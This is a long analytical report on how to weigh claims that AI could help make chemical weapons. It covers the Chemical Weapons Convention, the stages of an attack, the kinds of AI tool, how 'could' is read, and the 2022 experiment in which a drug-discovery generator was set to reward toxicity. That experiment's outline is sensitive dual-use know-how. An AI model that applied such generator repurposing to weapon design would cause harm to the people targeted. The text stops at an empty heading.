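# AI and chemical weapons: how to assess claims about what AI could do against evidence of what it does

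## Chemical weapons and the AI tools in question

AI tools that speed up ordinary chemistry could also help someone design harmful chemicals faster or with less training. In one experiment, researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery program, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. Both statements appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the international treaty banning these weapons. The experiment produced only a list of structures and predicted toxicities on a computer, which is a long way short of a weapon. This report examines how far the record of what AI has done supports the claims about what it could do.

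Diplomats, AI companies and arms control specialists have argued about AI's role in chemical and biological weapons since late 2022, when ChatGPT made a capable AI system available to anyone with an internet connection. Most of the public argument has concerned biological weapons. Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chemical chapter of Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025), finds that odd, because states and armed groups have used chemical weapons comparatively often in recent years.

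### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons much more broadly than shells or bombs filled with poison gas. Article II, in the text that the OPCW publishes, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a purpose that the treaty permits and keeps them in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons, even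 when stored apart from the chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The Convention's three schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors must check, but an unlisted chemical also becomes a weapon if someone intends it as one, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. For example, industry uses chlorine worldwide and no schedule lists it, yet according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, it is a chemical weapon if anyone releases it in war, terrorism or any other deliberate attempt to hurt people or animals. The legality of tear gas also depends on its purpose. Police may use it against riots, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

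A purpose test is hard to use in policing software because a farmer and a poisoner can ask the same question about the same substance, and the legal difference lies in their intentions, which the question does not show. The test is also broad enough to make cases hard to count. Under the treaty's wording, poisoning one person may qualify as readily as attacking a crowd, although national courts may read their own laws more narrowly. The Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes a California civil suit that alleges chatbot help in a domestic poisoning. Prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case for lack of evidence.

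Toxins, the poisons that living organisms make, fall under two treaties. Ricin, from the castor bean, harms through its chemical action on the body and so meets the definition above. Ricin and saxitoxin are the only toxins named in Schedule 1 of the Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also covers toxins, whether an organism or a chemist produced them, even though they cannot multiply or pass from one person to the next as a virus can. The International Committee of the Red Cross's overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, explains that toxins are chemicals by nature and that including them in the 1972 treaty was a step towards the chemical ban that governments then had in view.

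Both the chemical and biological weapons treaties cover toxins. Julian Perry Robinson, a scholar of chemical and biological weapons quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Lost in the Gap*, warned that officials under each treaty had treated toxins as the other treaty's responsibility. The overlap also affects evidence about AI. A ricin plot can be counted as either chemical or biological, so two analysts who classify it differently will report different totals from the same events.

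Ordinary explosives fall under neither treaty. A bomb kills by blast, heat and fragments, and the Convention does not prohibit military uses of chemicals that do not rely on their toxicity. Ibbotson and Shang (2025) apply the same reasoning to white phosphorus, which burns its victims with the heat of its reaction with oxygen. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reported two American explosions in 2025 in which the authorities said the perpetrators had consulted chatbots. For the same reason, these are not chemical weapons cases, even though the men's research included chemistry.

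### What the OPCW does

The OPCW has 193 member states and works mainly through their governments. Governments declare their activities with scheduled chemicals, and inspectors visit the sites to check that the declarations are accurate and complete. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory at very short notice. The organisation monitors international trade in scheduled chemicals, investigates reports that chemical weapons have been used, and helps governments keep dangerous chemicals away from people who would misuse them. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* sets out that each member must make the prohibited conduct a crime under its own law, so the treaty applies to private persons indirectly.

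The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has no authority over AI companies, and its working group on AI acknowledged that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The group, 15 specialists from 14 member states who met through 2025, could only recommend that the OPCW watch developments, talk to the makers of chemistry software and draw up a list of warning signs.

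### From idea to attack

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, split the making and use of a weapon of mass destruction into five stages. For a chemical weapon they come to this:

- **Research and development:** someone works out what to make and how it might be done.
- **Acquisition:** they obtain the materials and equipment.
- **Production:** they make the toxic chemical.
- **Weaponisation:** they turn the chemical into something that can serve as a weapon.
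- **Delivery:** they bring the weapon to its target and use it.

The whole plan fails if any one of these stages does. Blum insists that producing a poison is not itself an attack, but public discussion tends not to consider the stages after production.

AI does not affect all five stages equally. Bajema and Zarka argue that because an AI model learns from examples, it can help directly with a task only when someone has already turned the relevant knowledge into data that a computer can process, or when computer-controlled machines already do the work. AI can also help indirectly, through technologies such as 3D printing that turn digital designs into physical objects. By this reasoning, research is more exposed to AI than stages that consist of handling materials, because it consists largely of information. This is a sensible way to divide the problem, but the study's evidence is expert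 judgement, gathered through a year of interviews, a survey and a workshop. Bajema and Zarka chose that method because they found few historical cases to study.

### The tools behind the word "AI"

Policy writers often use "AI" to mean one of several products with little in common. Bajema and Zarka ask policymakers to stop discussing "the impact of AI" in general and to name the type of tool, the data behind it and the result that someone wants from it. They first distinguish predictive AI, which developers train on curated data to answer one well-defined kind of question, from generative AI, which produces new material and which they associate with models trained on vast amounts of internet text. This distinction doesn't fit chemistry tools very well. A program that invents molecules is generative, but its training data can be as specialised as a predictive model's. It is therefore more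 useful to judge claims about chemical weapons by asking what goes into each tool and what comes out.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A question or instruction in everyday language | Text, such as an explanation, a summary or a plan |
| Molecule generator | The properties that the user wants | Structures of new molecules that ought to have those properties |
| Toxicity predictor | The structure of a molecule | An estimate of the harm it would do |
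| Synthesis planner | A target molecule | A proposed series of reactions for making it |
| Automated laboratory | Digital instructions, or a goal | Results of physical experiments |

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text until it can write text itself. It is the only tool in the table that people can use without knowing chemistry, which is why fears about untrained people centre on it. The way it works does not guarantee that a fluent answer is correct, and a reader who cannot do the chemistry is less able to notice a mistake.

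Molecule generators and toxicity predictors are often used together. The generator proposes structures, the predictor scores them, and the software keeps those with the best scores. Drug companies set the scoring to reject toxic molecules, but arms control specialists worry that someone could set it to favor them.

The OPCW group cites a model that averaged 87 per cent balanced accuracy on nine kinds of toxicity test, in work covering 190,000 chemicals. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful substances a model correctly flags and the share of harmless ones it correctly clears. Repeated animal tests reproduce their results only about 81 per cent of the time, so the model did better than the method it might replace. That is impressive for routine safety screening, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would assess a newly invented molecule. The model infers a chemical's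 hazards from those of similar chemicals, so its predictions become less reliable as the similarity decreases.

Synthesis planners start from the molecule a chemist wants and work backwards to simpler ones, using patterns learned from large databases of past reactions. Chemists call this retrosynthesis. The output is a proposed route, and whether it works in the lab has traditionally depended on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. The working group judges that planning tools can make it easier to find a route. It names the skills of troubleshooting and scaling up, along with access to materials and equipment, as constraints that have historically held illicit chemistry back.

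Only automated laboratories handle actual substances, and they come in two forms. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions through a web interface, the provider's robots carry out the experiment, and the customers receive the data. In a study cited by the working group, the research organisation RAND identified 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses each new experiment based on the last result, with little human direction. Cloud laboratories are already in commercial use, but automated laboratories as a whole remain most common in advanced research settings. Because a cloud laboratory's provider handles the chemicals for the remote customer, it might notice a suspicious order. How likely this is depends on the checks each provider makes.

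These products are becoming less distinct. The working group describes "agentic" systems, which pursue a broad goal over a long period and coordinate several stages of design and evaluation by themselves. A chatbot connected to a synthesis planner and a cloud laboratory would combine three rows of the table. But evidence about one row does not apply to another without further argument. The experiment with the drug-discovery program concerned molecule generation and toxicity prediction, so it does not show whether a chatbot can guide a beginner.

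### States, groups and lone individuals

The OPCW says chemical weapons may re-emerge from three sources: state programmes, terrorist or other criminal groups, and individuals acting alone. Much of the AI debate treats these as a single "malicious actor", assumed to have either a government's resources or a novice's ignorance, depending on which assumption supports the argument.

A state that breaks the treaty has chemists and money, and it need not fear its own police. It can hide weapons research inside a company that appears to develop medicines. A chatbot's explanations are of little value to such a state, and specialised tools matter more. Blum notes that the former possessor states made fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the cold war, which suggests to him that designing an effective chemical weapon may be as hard as designing an effective drug. If so, software that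 helps with drug design might also help with weapon design. He expects states to be less interested in deadlier poisons than in irritants and incapacitating agents, which a government could pass off as riot control or pharmaceutical research. A small programme for assassination or sabotage is fairly easy to hide, but inspectors have a better chance of finding the special munitions, storage and trained troops that a programme for war needs.

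Organised groups have to work in secret with limited resources, and they may lack expertise. Blum thinks they are unlikely to use those resources to invent a new agent, because existing ones are toxic enough and a new one would need production and testing. AI could instead offer a group guidance with methods that others already know, through all five stages and not only the third. Islamic State, for example, produced a poor-quality chemical agent and then had little success in using it.

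A lone individual has the same needs and nobody to share the work with. Blum gives the example of an Islamic State supporter in Germany who made small amounts of ricin in 2018 despite having no scientific or laboratory experience. He got his instructions from human contacts over a messaging service. Blum observes that an AI system trained on internet data could in principle have supplied something similar. But the man found his help more than four years before ChatGPT existed, so the test of a chatbot in a case like his is whether it would have helped him more than his contacts did. The authorities arrested him before he could attack anyone, and Blum doubts that his planned device would have worked as a chemical weapon.

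## What a claim that AI "could" help asserts, and why the debate relies on such claims

Blum's remark that an AI system could in principle have given the man in Germany similar instructions is a possibility claim, meaning a claim that something could, may or might happen, with no probability attached. Most public warnings about AI and chemical weapons take this form. They are hard to assess because they don't specify who would act, with what tools or by when, so readers make different assumptions.

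### Four readings of "could"

Someone who says "AI could help make a chemical weapon" may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Reading | What the speaker asserts | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | No law of nature forbids it | An argument from known science |
| Possible for one step | Some AI system can do part of the work | A demonstration of that system doing that part |
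| Feasible for a given person | Someone with stated skills and means could carry out the whole plan now, with available tools | Tests with such people, or real cases |
| Likely by a given date | It will probably happen within a stated period | Records of attempts and successes, or forecasts by people with a good track record |

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticised nanotechnology forecasts for confusing physical possibility (what the laws of nature allow) with technical possibility (what people can build). Chemists have made chemical weapons for more than a century, and no law of nature prevents a computer from giving chemical advice. Hardly anyone disputes that it is physically possible for AI to help make these weapons, so people learn nothing new from a warning that means only this.

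A demonstration that an AI system can do one step is evidence, but it does not establish that anyone can complete the plan. A person's chance of completing all five of Bajema and Zarka's stages is the chance of completing the first, multiplied by the chance of completing each later stage once the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has an even chance at each of the four stages after research. If an AI system made success in research certain, their overall chance would still be only one in 16, or 6.25 per cent.

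How much the AI system raises the overall chance of success depends on how hard the research was without it. For someone with a one in ten chance of managing the research alone, the overall chance rises tenfold, from 0.625 to 6.25 per cent. For someone with a nine in ten chance, it rises by a ninth, from about 5.6 to 6.25 per cent. A demonstration of the research tool would look the same in both cases. If either person has no chance of obtaining the materials, their overall chance stays at zero.

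An attack that many people could carry out is still not likely to happen unless some of them try. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by their average chance of success, and testing an AI model doesn't measure how many people want to attack or how many will try. The two readings also cover different periods. A forecast for the next ten years may include the effects of tools that nobody has built yet, so an attack can be beyond a novice's ability today and still be likely within the decade.

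Writers often avoid "could" by saying that AI "lowers the bar", which sounds firmer but is about as vague. Lowering a high-jump bar from 3 metres to 2.5 still leaves it too high for anyone to clear, while lowering it from 1.5 metres to 1.2, a smaller change, lets many more people over. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know how high the bar was, how high it is now and how high the people in question can jump.

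### What happens to the word in practice

Four prominent texts, published between 2024 and 2026, show how easily writers and readers move between these readings.

The OPCW working group says in its 2026 report that it concentrated on developments relevant to the organisation's work and set aside "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". It describes AI as "already reshaping" legitimate chemistry, but describes misuse as something that could happen. The same tools "could be misused" to reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals, automation "may also lower technical barriers", and combining design software with remote laboratories "can in principle" spare the user from handling chemicals. This difference in wording is accurate, since the group had evidence of chemists using the tools and cites no case of a poisoner doing so. Although the group excluded speculation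 about distant technology, its findings on misuse are still claims about what is possible with existing tools.

In one paragraph, the group claims more than its evidence supports. It first says that models for predicting toxicity "can, in principle" be turned to finding harmful chemicals, and that public platforms "may allow" malicious actors to screen large numbers of molecules. It then says without qualification that this accessibility "lowers traditional knowledge and resource barriers" and makes misuse more feasible for people with little training in chemistry. The only study it cites there is the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, which specialists carried out, so it is no evidence about beginners. The misuse it describes, though, is only picking out chemicals "for further consideration", which is well short of making them.

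Chaudhry and Klein (2024) make a similar argument in two sentences of *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote this brief to the US government for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They infer from the 2022 experiment that AI "may democratize" the ability to create chemical weapons. In the next sentence they add chatbots and conclude, without citing a source, that the bar of expert knowledge "has been substantially lowered". They also describe the experiment's output as "novel chemical weapons" in one passage and, correctly, as "putatively toxic substances" in another.

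The brief cites a biology experiment in which Massachusetts Institute of Technology students without technical training spent an hour using chatbots to collect information about viruses and other agents that might cause a pandemic. The experiment measured what they could find out, not what they could make. For chemistry, it supports at most the claim that a chatbot can gather scattered information for someone who does not know where to look.

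Not all of Chaudhry and Klein's policy proposals need the stronger wording. They ask the government to require tests of whether general-purpose AI systems could assist with chemical weapons, and such tests are justified as long as that possibility remains open. They also want limits on releasing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which allow anyone who has them to run it), with the strictest limits for systems that testing has "shown to be dangerous". Those strictest limits would require evidence that Chaudhry and Klein take for granted in their earlier sentence.

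The third text, *The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025), is an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with the subtitle "How AI lowers the bar for chemical weapons". In the body, Jogalekar claims that AI tools "can" make the production and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable". He later concedes that lower barriers "may not necessarily" produce home laboratories that cause mass casualties. Someone who reads only the title and subtitle therefore takes away a stronger claim than the one Jogalekar defends.

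A respectable argument supports Jogalekar's phrase about probability. A small increase in the chance of something terrible can justify precautions that the same increase in the chance of a nuisance would not. But that argument requires at least a rough idea of the starting probability and of the increase, and he gives neither. His evidence is about what software can do with molecular structures, so it supports claims about single steps. He gets from there to "more probable" by his own judgement.

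The fourth text is a speech that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave at a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026. She said her agency was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks". According to LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*, one of them was that AI "might accelerate access to or the development of" chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. In the quoted passage, she did not specify who would use the AI, what type of AI it would be or when this might happen. Her claim could describe either a state laboratory that saved six months of work or a beginner who learned everything from a chatbot, and she did not say in that passage that MI6 had seen either.

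The press made the sentence more specific. Arab News' *British spy chief warns of AI’s ‘catastrophic risks’ and cyber disruption ahead* paraphrased it as a risk that rogue actors may use AI to develop such weapons. The headline in EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons* (2026) then singled out the chemical ones. Both outlets still described a possibility, but they changed "accelerate" to "develop" and added rogue actors as the users. Metreweli mentioned states and rogue actors elsewhere in the speech, when discussing the use and abuse of AI in general. Her original wording is also slightly uncertain, because *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) has her speaking of "access to the development of" these weapons, which is a narrower claim. She also said that "the peril is real" about AI as a whole, but a reader can easily attach that remark to the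 chemical threat.

### Why possibility claims dominate

There are few cases to discuss. April Arnold, who has worked on arms control compliance for the US government, and Al Mauroni, an analyst of American chemical and biological defence, observe in their policy commentary *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) that the United States lacks a solid record of incidents from which to judge threats. Such a record is also becoming harder to build. In 2024 the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland database on violent groups and unconventional weapons. The researchers still collect data but can no longer afford to maintain the database.

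Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Arnold and Mauroni argue that it cuts officials off from scientists and companies and leaves analysis so abstract that almost any scenario can seem plausible. Metreweli said in her speech that MI6's contacts with AI laboratories gave it an "unusual and privileged view", which may well be true, but nobody in her audience could check what it had seen. When an official says "might", outsiders can't tell whether the official knows of a particular plot and is protecting a source, or knows of none and is making a general inference.

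Some bodies use conditional language because governments have asked them to look ahead. The OPCW asked its working group for a forward-looking assessment, with questions about new capabilities, expected near-term progress and possible signs of misuse. The group heard 26 presentations from its own members, OPCW staff and outside experts, and reviewed scientific literature. This is a sensible way to assess where a technology is going, but the group did not investigate plots, so its silence about cases should not be read as a finding that there are none.

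Incentives also encourage claims about what AI "could" do, although the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. An AI developer that warns about its own models looks responsible and advertises their power, while one that denied any danger would face ruin if an attack followed. An intelligence chief is more likely to lose her job over an attack that nobody foresaw than over a warning that came to nothing. Advocacy groups need attention to influence legislation. Such claims are useful to all of them because no event can prove the claims wrong. Even ten years without an AI-assisted attack would be compatible with the claim that one could have happened.

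None of this makes the claims false, and the argument that officials raise alarms about these weapons to obtain money is weaker than it looks. Arnold and Mauroni accuse government offices of stretching their missions to please politicians, but they also report that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, through the Iraq war and the chemical attacks in Syria. If officials have been raising alarms to increase that budget, they have not had much success.

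Many of the people making the claims also come from other fields. By Arnold and Mauroni's account, speculative work by people from neighbouring or unrelated fields came to dominate the discussion after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and specialists in AI, synthetic biology and drones have now joined it. Their example involving AI is the idea that anyone with a chatbot can engineer a disease and kill large numbers of people. Their complaint about who is making the claims applies equally to chemical weapons, but their doubts about this scenario don't carry over, because making a pathogen and making a poison are different tasks. They allow that the concern may be valid, but before it displaces existing threats, such as Russia's continuing use of a toxic chemical in Ukraine, they ask for a threat assessment that goes beyond "proof of concept".

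Arnold and Mauroni have their own interest in the debate, because they speak for a profession that is losing offices and funding, and they recommend that governments and companies listen to it more. Their argument about expertise also applies to their own profession, since someone who has spent decades on chemical defence may be an outsider to AI. Knowing how past weapons programmes failed is valuable for judging the later stages of an attack, but it gives little guidance on how good next year's models will be.

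### The case for warning before there are cases

Warnings are about the future, so it is unreasonable to demand past cases in support of every one. A policy of waiting for confirmed cases would fail if the first confirmed AI-assisted chemical attack were also a large one. Controls also take time, so a government that starts work after the first attack may have nothing in place before a second. Jogalekar points out that 27 months passed between the first use of a Novichok nerve agent and the listing of such agents in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

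Conditional language can also be honest. A chemist who knows that a program can do something alarming, but not how many people would misuse it, should say so rather than invent a probability. Such a statement may be enough to justify further inquiry, such as testing the program, asking its makers about safeguards or looking for signs of misuse. It becomes misleading when other writers repeat it as though someone had already made those inquiries. Jogalekar's article and the Future of Life Institute's brief both build on the 2022 experiment, but neither tests whether a person could turn its output into a weapon.

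### When an "if" becomes a premise

Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, described this mistake well before today's chatbots. He was writing about the ethics of human enhancement, where people were debating immortality and mind-reading machines based on early results in nanotechnology. He called their reasoning "if and then". A sentence of this kind begins with a possible technology and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. Nordmann writes that "an imagined future overwhelms the present", because by the second half of the sentence the writer treats the technology as if it were on its way.

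In the debate about chemical weapons, this pattern starts with the claim that if a chatbot can guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon, then companies must restrict what chatbots say about chemistry. That conditional claim may be sound. But the discussion moves at once to which restrictions to adopt, who should enforce them and how much they would hinder science, and everyone involved reasons as though chatbots can guide beginners. Nobody has defended that premise, because it was introduced as a supposition.

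Nordmann describes several ways this happens. One is extrapolation. He cites the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words through a link to the brain. According to the minutes, patients had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and at a similar rate of progress communication might approach the speed of speech by 2020. That forecast depended entirely on the assumption that the trend would continue. Another is a reversal of the burden of proof. The person who predicts a new technology ought to provide evidence for it, but in the debates he criticises the sceptic has to prove that it will not arrive.

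He advises going back to examine the "if". He contrasts enhancement with global warming, where governments and the public became convinced that the trend was real before they argued about what to do. He also treats ethical concern as a scarce resource, so attention to a remote prospect reduces the attention left for present problems. Arnold and Mauroni make a similar complaint when they contrast the headlines about AI-enabled bioweapons with the chemical attacks going on in Ukraine.

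There are good objections to Nordmann's rule that people should attend to what is credible. How much attention a danger deserves also depends on how bad it would be, so an unlikely catastrophe may deserve more than a likely inconvenience. Speculation can also raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask, as *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues in the case of computing. And judgements of what is credible go out of date. In 2007 Nordmann gave, as an example of a reversed burden of proof, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Nineteen years later the head of MI6 was speaking of "imminent recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that improve AI. She may be mistaken about how near it is, but a government that had dismissed the subject in 2007 as a waste of concern would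 have been badly prepared.

Nordmann's objection to incredible futures has less force for chemical weapons than for immortality, which would need discoveries that nobody has made. Toxic chemicals, people willing to use them and AI systems with knowledge of chemistry all exist. His objection to treating the "if" as already established still applies in full, because how much AI changes what those people can do is an open question.

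Grunwald, another philosopher of technology, takes a middle position, accepting speculation about future technologies if writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. According to an opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School, the more a writer has to guess about a technology's features, the more theoretical the work should stay, because idealised examples cannot support practical recommendations. That rule is too strict for security policy, where governments often have to act on guesses, but it is still a useful check on documents that move from claims about what a technology "may" do to a list of new laws within a few pages.

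### Putting numbers on the words

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates for many years, proposed a different remedy in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he meant odds of about 65-to-35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20-to-80 to 80-to-20 in favour.

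Kent wanted analysts to tie each expression to a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" would mean about 93 per cent, give or take 6; "probable" about 75 per cent, give or take 12; "probably not" about 30 per cent, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" about 7 per cent, give or take 5. He reserved "possible", "could", "may" and "might" for important matters on which the analyst could not estimate the odds. Under that convention, Metreweli's "might" would mean that MI6 had no estimate. But she was not bound by any such convention, so her audience could not know whether MI6 lacked an estimate or preferred not to give one.

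A warning in Kent's spirit might read, "There is a 1 to 5 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, a court or official inquiry will find that a chatbot contributed to a chemical attack." The figures are invented, but anyone writing a warning in this form has to name an event, a date and a standard of proof. If two experts who both say that AI "could" help gave figures, they might find that one means 1 per cent and the other 40.

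Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that figures would make estimates look more precise than the evidence allowed. That worry is stronger for AI and chemical weapons than it was for Yugoslavia, where analysts could at least count divisions near the border. Readers tend to remember a number and forget how little evidence supported it. A range reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the ends of the range are guesses too.

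Kent's scale also works badly for rare events. Its lowest term short of impossibility, "almost certainly not", covers 2 to 12 per cent. Yearly risks of one in 100 and one in 10,000 both fall below that range, yet the difference between them matters a great deal for an attack that might kill thousands. Experience will not quickly correct a bad estimate either. If the risk is one in 100 each year, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 years will pass without an attack. If it is one in 1,000, the chance is 98 per cent. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the lower estimate was closer.

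## Demonstration in principle: the toxic-molecule experiment of 2022 and automated laboratories

A demonstration in principle tests one step under research conditions. The best-known example is the drug-discovery experiment of 2022. Jogalekar, the Future of Life Institute and the OPCW's advisers all rely on it, so it matters what the researchers did and did not do.

### A talk about misuse

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. For the 2021 meeting it asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in Raleigh, North Carolina, to give a talk on how people could misuse AI in its field. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina wrote up the work with Filippa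 Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their short paper in March 2022. They wrote on its opening page that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us", even though the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. Ekins reproduces that page in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

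The company's molecule generator, MegaSyn, normally rewards predicted action on the intended target in the body and penalises predicted toxicity. The researchers turned the penalty for toxicity into a reward. They also steered the program towards compounds such as the nerve agent VX to narrow down the enormous number of possible molecules.

In less than six hours on the company's server, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included VX itself and many other known chemical warfare agents, which the researchers identified by comparing the structures with public databases. Many others were new and looked equally plausible to them, and the models predicted that these would be more toxic than publicly known agents. This surprised the researchers, because the known agents were not in the training data.

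Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the paper omits the details of the method. By Ekins's account, he and his co-authors censored the text, Spiez Laboratory approved it before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. Leaving the details out was responsible, but it weakens the paper as evidence because, although the reviewers had access to the method, other scientists cannot repeat the experiment from the published text alone.

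### What a prediction is worth

The experiment shows that software built to find medicines can, after a small change, propose structures that other software predicts to be highly toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, interprets the result the same way and attributes the danger to how easily the researchers redirected the program. That ease does not depend on whether any particular structure is really toxic.

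The program generated VX, which is certainly deadly, and this is the best evidence that its predictions have some validity. But the researchers had pointed the search towards compounds like VX, so finding it was less remarkable than it would have been in an undirected search. Finding VX is also weak evidence about the new molecules. Toxicity models become less reliable as structures grow less familiar, and there are few, if any, measurements for checking a prediction that something is deadlier than every publicly known agent.

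Searching through many candidates makes errors more common among the results. Software that keeps the highest-scoring molecules will keep toxic ones, but also harmless ones whose toxicity it has overestimated. Suppose, for illustration, that a program proposes a million molecules and that one in 100 is extremely toxic. Suppose also that a model correctly classifies 87 per cent of the extremely toxic molecules and 87 per cent of the rest, the average accuracy that the OPCW's advisers cite for a model used in ordinary safety screening. It would flag 8,700 of the 10,000 extremely toxic molecules, but also 128,700 of the other 990,000. Only about 6 per cent of the flagged molecules would be extremely toxic. MegaSyn's models may have done better or worse.

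The same arithmetic partly supports people who find the experiment alarming. If only 6 per cent of the 40,000 molecules were as toxic as predicted, the list would still contain about 2,400 of them. But identifying them would require making and testing the molecules, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

Many molecules that look reasonable on a screen are also hard or impossible to make. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of increasingly demanding checks on AI-generated molecules. The easiest is whether standard software can read the output as a valid molecule. Only 59 to 84 per cent of the output from one method reviewed in the paper passed this check when the method ran without an extra constraint. More demanding checks use quantum mechanics to calculate whether a structure is viable, or planning software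 to look for a way of making it. The most demanding is to make the substance in a laboratory.

The planning software is improving quickly, but from a low base. One system in the review, which designs molecules and plans their synthesis together, raised the success rate for synthesis from 5 to 35 per cent, so most of its attempts still failed. MegaSyn may have had an advantage because the company trained it mainly on drug-like molecules that chemists can make. That improves the odds that chemists could make the molecules on its list, but doesn't guarantee it for any particular one.

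Stability is another difficulty. Alampara and colleagues report a test involving twelve hypothetical inorganic crystals. Calculations had indicated that all twelve were stable, but attempts to make them had failed. An AI model correctly classed them all as impossible to make, so software can also help with this problem. The crystals are chemically very different from nerve agents, but any compound that exists only as a calculation may likewise prove impossible to make. A compound that can be made may still break down too quickly to be of use. Bajema and Zarka list stability among the properties of a chemical weapon that still take hands-on expertise and experiment to get right.

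### Does anyone need a new agent?

The strongest criticism of the experiment is that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents, which would matter even if every prediction were correct. Von Csefalvay (2022) makes this argument in *A different shade of grey*, a reply published about a month after the paper, and calls the fear of AI-designed agents an "unreasonable spectre". A new molecule benefits an attacker only if it does something that a known one does not. There is also no record of how to make the new molecule or whether it works, so for most purposes it is the worse choice.

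The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka consulted largely agree that there is little incentive to innovate where existing methods already work. They expect AI to refine known classes of agent more than to create fundamentally new ones. Blum likewise doubts that armed groups would spend scarce resources on inventing a new agent.

The criticism applies less to states. A government planning a deniable assassination might want a poison that foreign laboratories are not looking for, and it could afford to have chemists make and test many candidates. The OPCW working group takes this possibility seriously enough to suggest that the organisation itself use AI design tools to anticipate dangerous chemicals that the treaty's schedules may not cover. Such a chemical would still be illegal as a weapon under the general purpose criterion, but investigators might need longer to identify it.

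Another defence of the paper is that its authors were addressing their own profession, and the molecules did not have to be real for that purpose. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for people who use AI in drug discovery. The company's history supports this reason for publishing, because its staff had spent decades building such tools without thinking about misuse, and other companies had probably not thought about it either.

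Some chemists have since taken up the warning. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* argues that machine-learning tools for chemistry are now open to anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge, and it proposes restricting sensitive data. *HybridMolGen*, which describes a newer molecule generator, states that the same method could produce toxic compounds, and the developers commit to filtering out molecules with high predicted toxicity. One paper can't show how common such precautions have become, and the developers do not say that the 2022 experiment prompted theirs.

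Alampara and colleagues combine the criticism and the defence. They judge that making the agents MegaSyn proposed would take expertise, controlled ingredients and specialised equipment far beyond the reach of most non-state actors. They still warn against complacency, because a model that makes the technical work even slightly easier could add to what a malicious person can do. This seems the fairest reading of the experiment, although it leaves open how much easier a model would make the work.

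In his slides, Ekins credits the paper with getting more people to engage with the problem, but he also asks whether it should have been published at all. He advises researchers to weigh benefits and risks before starting such work and to consider not doing it. He also worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

### How the result reached policymakers

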